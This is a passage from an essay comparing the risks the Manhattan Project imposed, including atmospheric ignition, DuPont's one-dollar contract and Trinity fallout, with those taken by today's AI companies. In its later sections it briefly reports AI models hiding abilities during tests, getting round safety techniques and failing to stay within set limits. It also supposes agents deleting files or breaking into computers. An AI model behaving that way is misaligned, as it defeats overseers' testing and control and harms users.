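People's worry seems to have depended on whether they had done the calculation themselves. Bethe said he never thought about atmospheric ignition at Trinity and worried only that the bomb wouldn't go off. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the project from Washington, had heard the joke a few minutes before the explosion. When the light lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

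Physicists made the missing measurements in the early 1950s, using an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists involved, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the measurements mattered. They showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so Bethe had been right. But the Army had exploded the first bomb and several more before anyone made these measurements.

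### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that, in her account, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of vaporising the world was less than three in a million, and the calculations came out just below that. Horgan gives the figure as one in *three million*, a ninth as large, but this seems to be a slip. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million would have meant:

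2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

There are good reasons to doubt the story. Many of Compton's remarks in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the conversation took place. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. The surviving calculations compare energy gained with energy lost, and none of them gives a probability.

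Bethe's reply is right about nitrogen but doesn't quite settle what risk the project took. Before an experiment confirms a calculation, there is some chance that the calculation contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that, when experts say a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the possibility that their argument is wrong. Suppose that an outsider in 1945 gave the physicists' argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and thought that, if it did, the air had a one-in-a-thousand chance of igniting. The risk, as far as the outsider could tell, was then:

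1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

These numbers are invented, but one in a thousand is not an unfairly high estimate of how often good physicists make mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Ord discusses both calculations in *The Precipice* (2020) and thinks the physicists' record was not good enough to stake humanity's future on.

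If Buck's story is true, one physicist chose the level of risk that everyone alive would have to accept; otherwise, it isn't clear that anyone chose a level.

### DuPont's dollar

The project needed plutonium, which nobody had made in more than tiny quantities. In the autumn of 1942, Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the factories. The directors were reluctant. Their engineers had little experience of nuclear physics, and the company's own review found that regular production by 1945 was unlikely. Groves told them that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who later became DuPont's president, as saying that it had become "a question of patriotic duty".

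The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* sets out the contract that followed. The government would pay all of DuPont's costs and a fixed fee of one dollar, and DuPont would return any profit. The government would own any patents from the work and protect the company against losses and liabilities. DuPont also refused to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war. Groves later recalled that government auditors asked the company to give back 33 cents because the contract ended early.

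Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president during the war, explained the one-dollar fee in an interview on Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history website. He said the company wanted to help the country, but that its offer was "not entirely unselfish". DuPont had made 40% of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later accused it of encouraging war to sell explosives and called such firms "merchants of death". Carpenter thought the accusation was silly but didn't want to hear it again. DuPont gave up a normal fee partly to protect its reputation, which mattered to its future business.

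DuPont was also protecting itself from ruin. Carpenter called the possible losses from an accident "cataclysmic" and insisted that the government carry the risk. About 50,000 people were working at Hanford, the site in Washington state where DuPont was building its reactors, and he said nobody was quite sure the chain reaction would stay under control. Greenewalt similarly wanted the University of Chicago to run a smaller reactor in Tennessee while DuPont's staff trained on it. He wrote in his diary that this way "we get what we want and duck liability".

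So the directors could be self-interested without seeking a profit. They wanted a good reputation and no lawsuits, and the contract gave them a fair chance of both. If a company's desire for money makes the risks it imposes more disrespectful, it is hard to see why a desire to avoid bad publicity would not.

### The contractors who took a fee

Other companies on the project accepted ordinary fees. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photography company Kodak, ran a plant at Oak Ridge that used large magnets to separate uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It arranged the magnets in ovals called racetracks, and the government paid it $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven racetracks and less for any others. With seven racetracks running, its monthly fee would have been:

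$22,500 + (7 × $7,500) = $75,000

DuPont and Tennessee Eastman are therefore close to a real-life example of the matched cases. Both worked in secret for the same general and helped to build the same kind of weapon, but only Tennessee Eastman made money from it. If profit makes it much worse to impose a risk, Tennessee Eastman's managers at Oak Ridge did something much worse than DuPont's managers at Hanford. Few people who have written about the project seem to think so. Critics of the bomb usually blame both companies or neither, and blame the government more.

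One explanation is that the fee was small compared with what was at stake. Another is that it gave Tennessee Eastman no reason to be careless. Under this kind of contract, a company that skips a safety measure saves the government's money, not its own, whether its fee is $1 or $75,000 a month. DuPont's giving up its fee would therefore have added little safety.

DuPont's protection against losses could have had the opposite effect, since the company would not have had to pay for an accident. It seems to have been careful anyway. It moved the smaller reactor away from its planned site near Chicago after the physicist John Wheeler warned that an accident could spread lethal radiation for five miles. About 8,750 people lived within that distance.

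But DuPont took less care to protect its neighbours at Hanford. During 1945 its plants there released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, and people living downwind learned about it only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of documents. Many of these people later sued DuPont and General Electric, which had taken over the site in 1946. The government's promise to protect the companies still held, so taxpayers paid for their defence. The last claims ended in 2015.

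DuPont kept its promise to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it left the following year even though the Secretary of War pleaded with Carpenter to stay. A company that earned a percentage of the cost would have had a reason to keep the factories running. Carpenter remembered that General Electric was "very anxious" to take them over, perhaps because it hoped to sell nuclear power one day. DuPont came back in 1950, when the government asked it to build reactors in South Carolina for the hydrogen bomb. Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* show that its fee was again one dollar, this time per year. Refusing a profit kept DuPont from having a financial interest in the arms race, but it continued to supply the arms race until 1989.

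### The race with Germany

The best defence of the Manhattan Project is that Germany might have built the bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered fission in 1938, and the prospect of only Adolf Hitler having nuclear weapons was frightening. Few public purposes have been more important than preventing that, so on McCarthy's view that a greater benefit can justify a greater risk, it might have justified a small chance of disaster.

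It was also why many of the scientists joined. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought the Allies needed the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year he learned of intelligence reports that the Germans had given up their own attempt. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

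Rotblat was writing forty years later, but Groves said something similar under oath in 1954. He testified that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had no doubt "that Russia was our enemy", and that he had run the project on that basis. DuPont's directors, however, had heard about a race with the Germans.

Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He asked others why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Security officers made Rotblat promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so most of them never had to consider whether his reason applied to them.

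Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before Trinity, but the project did not slow down. By then its leaders had turned to Japan. A committee that oversaw the project had discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, so Japan was not simply a late excuse for continuing. Ending the war in the Pacific was also a public purpose, since thousands of people were dying in it every day. Historians still disagree about whether the bomb was necessary to end it.

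But the new purpose justified less risk than the old one. Nobody in the American government had good reason to think that Japan was close to building a bomb, so waiting a few months for a better test site or more measurements would not have let an enemy build one first. More people might have died in the war during the delay. Even so, someone needed to ask whether the benefit was still worth the danger, and Rotblat's story suggests that the people best placed to ask were discouraged from doing so.

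Diplomacy influenced the date of the test as much as the fighting did. President Truman's talks with Joseph Stalin at Potsdam opened on 17 July, and the government wanted to know before they began whether it had a working bomb. The project's chief meteorologist would have preferred to wait a few days for better weather, since rain could bring radioactive dust down on nearby towns. Groves went ahead on the 16th, after a storm had delayed the test by an hour and a half. People would have little sympathy for a company that rushed a dangerous test to announce the result before a shareholders' meeting.

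### Who knew about it

The government had more authority to run such a project than a company would have. Voters had elected Roosevelt, and Congress had declared war and voted money for the Army. But much of the project's funding was hidden in the Army's budget, and most members of Congress approved it without knowing what it was for. By the summer of 1944, the War Department had told seven congressional leaders about the bomb. Truman, who ran a Senate committee that looked for waste in war contracts, asked about the Hanford site in 1943, but the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got a full account only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

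Secrecy affected the company too. Carpenter said that the nine members of DuPont's executive committee knew what the work was, and the thirty members of the full board approved it without discussion. Groves said that each director had the details face down on the table and nobody turned them over. Carpenter could not remember this and suspected Groves of being dramatic, though he recalled warning the board that the results might be catastrophic. According to Hagley, the contract left out the product and the location of the plant, and a separate top-secret letter explained its terms.

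It is even harder to find an elected politician who considered the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Serber later complained that Compton had let the subject get into a document that went to Washington, so officials kept asking about it. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the episode in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that anyone had raised the risk with the president. Hitler did hear about it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling over a burning planet.

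There was a good reason for most of this secrecy. Germany would have learned from a public debate in 1943 that the Americans thought an atomic bomb could work. But the government could have consulted more people without alerting Germany. It could have asked a few physicists from outside the project to look for mistakes in the ignition argument, or told the congressional leaders who already knew about the bomb that there was a question about its safety.

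Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, gave some idea of how the argument might have looked to such people. In March 1946, before the Navy and Army tested a bomb underwater, he wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a great catastrophe seemed "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His main worry was that the public would turn against science if it found out how casually scientists had treated the danger.

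People in other countries had no say in the test. Britain and the United States had agreed that neither would use the bomb without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945, but the agreement covered attacks on an enemy, not the risks of a test. Someone in Argentina or Sweden was in the same position as the herder. If the atmosphere had been able to burn, she would have died because of a decision her government didn't know about.

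### The people downwind of Trinity

The Trinity test turned out to carry no risk of igniting the atmosphere, but it endangered people in New Mexico and probably killed some of them.

The Army described the Trinity site as remote, but some families lived about 12 miles away, and nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles. The project had been far more cautious at Hanford, where Groves wanted at least 20 miles between the reactors and any town of a thousand people. About a month before the test, two physicists at Los Alamos warned that radioactive dust could fall on nearby communities. A project doctor took their concerns to Groves, who reportedly asked him whether he was some kind of newspaper propagandist. Groves did allow preparations. About 160 soldiers waited with trucks in case they had to evacuate people, and teams with radiation meters followed the cloud.

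Nobody warned the residents before the test. Afterwards the Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded and injured no one. It added that gas shells might require moving a few people from their homes temporarily, which would have explained an evacuation without mentioning radiation. The soldiers did not move anyone, although the monitors found high radiation readings in places and later found a family living in a canyon they had thought was empty. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a wide area. He recommended that any future test be held at least 150 miles from where people lived.

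Many people nearby collected rainwater from their roofs, grew their own vegetables and drank milk from their own animals. Ash settled on the roofs, vegetables and animals. Barbara Kent, who was 13 and at a dance camp in the mountains, remembered the girls playing in the ash and rubbing it on their faces, thinking it was warm snow.

Kodak found out about the fallout before most of these families did. Later in 1945 it discovered dark spots on some of its X-ray film and traced them to packaging made at a mill in Indiana, more than a thousand miles from the test. The mill had used river water that contained radioactive particles. A Kodak physicist worked out that an atomic explosion had probably caused the contamination. A Kodak subsidiary had been paid to help make uranium for the project.

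Researchers did not study what had happened to the residents until much later. In 2010 a team working for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that monitors had measured radiation in public areas at about 10,000 times the level now allowed, and that nobody had properly assessed how much radiation people took in through food and water. The National Cancer Institute tried to do this in 2020, by which time most of the people were dead. Its researchers had to estimate doses from a few old measurements and from interviews about what people had eaten and drunk. They concluded that the test had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, though they could not say which ones. Most of the cancers in the area would have happened without the test. The government is partly responsible for the uncertainty because it did not follow up the people it had exposed.

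Compensation took even longer. In 1990 Congress set up payments of $50,000 each for people who had lived downwind of the later tests in Nevada and had developed certain cancers. The law also covered people who had taken part in tests, including Trinity, but not the civilians who lived near Trinity. Residents campaigned for a change, and in 2005 Tina Cordova and Fred Tyler founded the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium. In 2023 and 2024 the Senate voted to include New Mexico, but the House did not agree, and the programme expired in June 2024.

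Congress revived the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in July 2025, as part of a large tax and spending law, and finally included New Mexico. People who lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can now claim $100,000. They don't have to prove that Trinity caused the cancer, and families can claim for people who have died. The law came almost exactly eighty years after the test, so a child who was five when the ash fell was 85 by the time she could apply. Allowing for inflation, $100,000 in 2025 was worth less than the $50,000 that people downwind of the Nevada tests had been able to claim in 1990.

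This is the one policy of the three Nozick considered that pays only the people who suffer harm. Someone who drank the same water and never became ill gets nothing for the risk or for decades of worry. The policy still gives residents more than they could have got in court, where the government's immunity would have been an obstacle.

### What a fee would have changed

If DuPont had charged a fee of 3%, which would not have been unusual, it would have made roughly $10 million on its wartime work, whose cost Carpenter put at $300 million to $400 million. That would have cost each of the about 140 million Americans around 7 cents. The families near Trinity would have had the same ash in their water. Any danger of igniting the atmosphere would have been no greater, and the rest of the world would still not have known about it.

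The dollar fee did some good. Expecting to make $10 million would have given DuPont's directors another reason to believe reassuring reports about safety. Because the government owned the patents, no company could charge the public for using discoveries the public had already paid for. DuPont could also leave the project in 1946 without losing any income. These arrangements benefited taxpayers and made it easier to think clearly, but someone who lived downwind would still have the same complaint.

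Her complaint is partly about how the gains were divided, but it differs from the complaint against a company that enriches its owners. The main benefit of the project was supposed to be an earlier end to the war, and some New Mexicans had more reason than most to want one. About 1,800 soldiers from the state were serving in the Philippines when Japan invaded, and those who survived the Bataan Death March were still prisoners in 1945. A mother near Trinity whose son came home from a Japanese camp might have thought the test worth it, but a mother in Boston could get the same benefit without the fallout. The government could have made this fairer by paying to move people away for a few weeks or for their medical care afterwards. Either would have added little to the project's cost of about $2 billion.

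The project's motives also differed less from a company's than one might expect. Most of its leaders sincerely wanted to win the war, which is a better reason to endanger people than wanting to be rich. But they also wanted to see whether the bomb would work, impress the Soviets, stay out of court and protect their reputations. Fear of publicity was the main reason families near Trinity were not told to stay indoors and throw away their milk, and the wish for secrecy persisted for many years after any military reason for it had ended.

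The government's strongest advantage was its authority, though it used less of that authority than it could have. It had a real claim to decide for American citizens in wartime, but the few politicians who knew about the bomb seem never to have considered the greatest danger its physicists had discussed. It had no such claim to decide for the rest of the world. Whatever authority it had over the people of New Mexico came with a duty to look after them, a stronger duty than a private company testing a bomb in the desert would have had. The wrong done to them may therefore have been worse because a state was responsible.

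## Private AI companies compared with a state AI programme

Several private companies are building AI systems that their leaders say might kill everyone. The companies hope to make money from these systems, and no electorate has approved the risk, so of today's businesses they are probably the most similar to the company in the matched cases. But nobody knows how large the risk is, and the benefits the companies promise go far beyond cheap electricity.

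### What the companies earn and who owns them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its accounts because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest stock-market debut on record, and another $26 billion by selling shares privately. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar promises of shares, or $1.1 trillion without them.

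Anthropic's sales have grown very quickly. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and it took in almost $17 billion more in the third quarter. Whether it makes a profit depends on the measure. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) gives an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion for the same months. In the third quarter, its operating loss was $567 million.

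The seven founders have become very rich all the same. By the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of them sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO and kept about 240 million, including options. At $83 a share:

3,378,378 × $83 ≈ $280 million

240,000,000 × $83 ≈ $20 billion

In the matched cases, the owners' profit depended on the catastrophe not happening. The founders' gains depend much less on avoiding it, because investors are paying now for profits they expect years later. Someone who sells shares this year could enjoy the money for ten years before a catastrophe happens. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) lists such a delay as one reason people who would hate humanity to die out might still have an incentive to risk it. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so a wish for personal luxury may explain little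 of what they do.

The rest of the company belongs to employees and investors, including Google and Amazon. According to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), index funds will probably bring the shares into many Americans' retirement accounts. An office worker in Ohio may then own a tiny part of a company that endangers her, but the herder, who has no retirement account, would not gain a share this way.

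OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not yet sold shares to the public. In October 2025 it announced that the nonprofit foundation that controls it held about 26% of its shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual revenue at about $70 billion. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and SpaceX owns xAI, so the shareholders behind these two AI developers also own a search engine or a rocket business.

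### The risks their leaders have stated

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation was 10% to 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower claim. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Elon Musk of xAI has suggested a 10% to 20% chance that AI goes badly wrong. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

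None of these figures comes from a calculation, and they concern AI as a whole, not one company's next model. They are still much larger than the other risks people have taken with everyone's lives. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million risk that Compton may have mentioned to Pearl Buck. At the earlier price of $1 million a life, a 10% risk of death would cost each person $100,000, but dividing all of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion among 8 billion people would give each of them less than $190.

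Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, the document that American law requires before an IPO. It wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. But Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whose Risks Count?* that American rules make a company disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would think it important, so it has to disclose a risk to other people only if that risk might cost the company money.

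They compared 1,901 incidents in which AI systems had done harm with the filings of the companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of technical failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democracy. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everybody else. An investor who reads the warning can decide not to buy, but the herder gets no prospectus and couldn't opt out of the risk even if she got one.

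### Häggström's argument

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap. Anyone sensible would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Altman in August 2025, when Altman was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Nobody could give Altman reliable odds. There were 8 billion lives at stake instead of four, though there was also much more to gain than five minutes. Unlike the driver, Altman did not ask the people whose lives were at stake. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

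The comparison with the taxi settles the matter only if the model's benefits are fairly ordinary, as those of one new chatbot probably are. Suppose a typical person has 40 years left to live. A 1% chance of death then shortens her life by about five months on average. Jumping the bridge to save five minutes is absurd at that risk, but a technology that gave her an extra healthy year might be worth it to her. If the risk were 10%, the technology would have to give her more than four years.

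The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a name, the "Faust parameter", for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%, because humanity faces other dangers that AI might help it survive. Häggström declines to give his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying the number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction after 35 releases would be:

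1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51

This assumes that the risks are independent, but they may not be, since thirty harmless releases would be some evidence that the thirty-first was safe. Still, companies release models often, and keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require a risk below 0.06% for each.

Companies say that they test for dangerous abilities before release. Häggström thinks these tests cannot show that the risk is small. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will ask a model to do. A clever enough model might hide its abilities during the tests. And the testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. Anthropic has conceded part of this. Nolan reports that the company wrote in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they share its aims "may decline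 as a result".

Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI in this way is "morally impermissible". People who think AI could never kill everyone will reject his premise. He replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have not done so.

### How much profit explains

Häggström brings money into the argument only afterwards, when he asks why the companies carry on. They can't be ignorant of the danger, since their leaders talk about it so much. He suggests that they think someone else will build the technology if they don't, that each company trusts itself more than its rivals, that their engineers are overconfident, and that the market rewards the companies in the short term. He believes all of these contribute but none is an excuse.

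The case for impermissibility shouldn't depend on profit. Suppose a taxi driver wants to jump a moving bridge because he earns more if he finishes the trip early. His passengers should refuse to let him, and they should also refuse a volunteer who drives for a charity and hates being late. Knowing the odds does make a driver more blameworthy. Someone who believes the jump has a 10% chance of killing his passengers and jumps anyway is worse than someone who hasn't noticed that the bridge is moving, whatever either of them earns.

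Profit probably explains more of what the companies do than its place at the end of his list suggests. The companies began with idealism and mutual distrust. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI did not trust OpenAI. But they also needed money for computer chips. Anthropic calls building advanced AI one of the most "capital-intensive endeavors in history", and most investors provide capital on that scale only if they expect a return.

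AI Impacts describes someone who must decide whether to cancel the largest AI model yet. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. She values humanity's future a great deal, but not ten times as much as her career. Even if she valued it exactly ten times as much, the expected loss from going ahead would be:

1% × 10 careers = 0.1 careers

She would lose more than that by cancelling, so she goes ahead. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, and she has no selfish reason to count it. A government scientist also has a career to lose, but probably not $20 billion in shares.

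### Paying for safety research

One defence of the companies is that profit makes everyone safer. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that researchers need access to the most powerful models to study their dangers, and that such models are too expensive for a university or charity to build. On this view, customers and investors pay for research that nobody else would fund.

The companies employ many safety researchers, but a shortage of money no longer seems to limit their safety work. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still had about $131 billion. Khaleej Times puts its commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic effects, about 0.02% of the computing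 commitments. The pledge covers only one kind of harm, so it does not measure the company's whole effort to reduce harm, but much larger sums are going into making AI more powerful.

The research also has to reduce the danger by more than the company increases it. Suppose Anthropic's work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but competition from Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, which adds two percentage points. The risk is then 11%, and everyone would have been safer without the company. Nobody knows the real figures. If the company reduced the risk overall, it would have a good defence, and the founders' wealth would be no more objectionable than the vaccine maker's.

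### Sharing the benefits

The companies also say that the public gets most of the benefit. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators usually keep about 2% of the value they create supports this claim. But the Los Angeles Times quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry. His statement doesn't cover the benefit to people who find a chatbot useful and pay little or nothing for it.

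Some of the promised benefits would reach the herder too. Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that AI might let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. A cure for malaria would help her in a way that cheap electricity would not, perhaps enough to make up for a real risk.

But she could have the cure later and more safely, so the fair comparison is with developing AI slowly, not with giving it up. Suppose that ten more years of care would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. With 8 billion people alive, this would save 720 million expected lives. About 60 million people die each year, so 600 million would die during the delay. AI could not have saved all of them, and many would have been very old. The delay therefore looks better even before counting future generations, but the margin is small enough that impatience is not foolish. If ten years of care reduced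 the risk only from 2% to 1%, the delay would save 80 million expected lives, and hurrying might be right.

Anyone who builds AI can make this kind of argument. A state programme that cured malaria could use the same defence, and it could also give the medicine away.

### What rivals would do

Companies most often defend themselves by arguing that stopping alone would achieve nothing. According to thezvi, Anthropic has made clear that it will not slow down by itself, although Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down.

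AI Impacts notes that if many people each expect the others to build dangerous systems, each has a reason to join in, even those who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone. Häggström compares joining in for this reason to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

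Suppose that five companies together create a 10% risk, and that if any one of them stopped, the risk would fall only to 9.8%. Each company then adds 0.2 percentage points, which is 16 million expected deaths among 8 billion people and 2,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in the matched cases. A company can defend itself by saying that it adds very little only if someone at least as careless would take its place at once. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can't easily claim both that its models are far ahead and that its absence would make no difference.

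States make the same argument. The Manhattan Project's leaders had better grounds for it while they feared a German bomb. The argument no longer holds once the rivals agree to stop, so it is fair to ask whether a company is working towards such an agreement. One sign would be its support for enforceable limits on everyone, including itself. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, thinks the large AI companies have asked only for rules that amount to self-regulation.

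### Whether talk of extinction helps the industry

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger because it benefits them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies talk about hypothetical future disasters. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the companies that build such powerful machines can control them. He notes that in March 2023 Musk and others called for a pause in training new models, but none of the executives observed it. Later that year, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

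This shows that the warnings have been convenient, but people can believe what it suits them to say. It also does not explain why researchers with nothing to sell, such as Häggström, are worried. And the companies don't always behave as the theory predicts. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue the wrong aims. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew it up.

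Thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's prospectus is nearly the opposite of Kayser-Bril's. He thinks the company mentions extinction only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal business. A company that predicted the end of the world mainly to attract investors would probably have said more about it in its prospectus. Listing a risk there also makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true, so the warning is not much of a confession.

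If Kayser-Bril is right, the companies are imposing a smaller risk than they claim and deceiving the public for money. That deception would be wrong, but it would be a different wrong from risking everyone's lives.

### Whether profit has made the companies less careful

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is a strong example for critics of profit, because a company with a strong reputation for safety relaxed its rules while its revenue was growing faster than almost any other company's.

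In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. OpenAI gave up sales while it was trying to raise money and preparing for an IPO.

Neither case isolates the effect of profit. A charity that believed it was more careful than its rivals might also have dropped a promise to stop, because stopping would let them overtake it. Shelving a faulty product can also protect profits. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files or break into another company's computers, and the developer would face lawsuits and lose contracts.

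This suggests that a company seeking profit has good reasons to avoid disasters it would survive and much weaker ones to avoid extinction. Thezvi remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. Suppose an investor can put money into a careful company that will pay him $100, or a careless one that will pay $110 but has a 10% chance of ending the world. The expected payments are:

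careful company: $100

careless company: 90% × $110 = $99

But the investor can't spend anything if he is dead, so he may compare only the cases in which he survives. In those cases, the careless company pays $10 more. He would prefer not to die, but he knows the company will go ahead with or without his small investment.

How AI companies pay for their computers may matter more than greed. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon $110 billion over ten years, and owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. Spread evenly, that is $5.5 billion every six months, and Amazon is only one of its suppliers. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in development, which would cover part of the bill. But thezvi says that, according to the prospectus, the business will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists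 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, who says the company is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

Outside shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry, because the founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. The company also gave up business in February 2026 by refusing to let the American government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its leaders can evidently turn down money, but it is unknown whether they would accept a much larger loss to avoid a danger that customers cannot see, because nobody outside the companies can tell how often that choice has come up.

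Profit has probably increased the risk by making the AI industry larger and faster. There is less evidence that it makes a given company more careless than a government would be in the same race. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, but its leaders still hurried the Trinity test to have a result in time for the Potsdam Conference.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task. It said the aim was to win a race with China. It wanted the government to give AI companies and data centre owners long-term contracts and priority for supplies. The owners would therefore have kept making money, with the government as a large customer.

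The government has not adopted that plan. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools that draw on the national laboratories' computers and data. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up research and relies on private companies for much of its technology. A full takeover remains possible, and Nolan includes nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. If the government had to pay the market price, it would owe the owners about $1.5 trillion. They would then still profit from having created the risk, even if the takeover was meant to prevent that.

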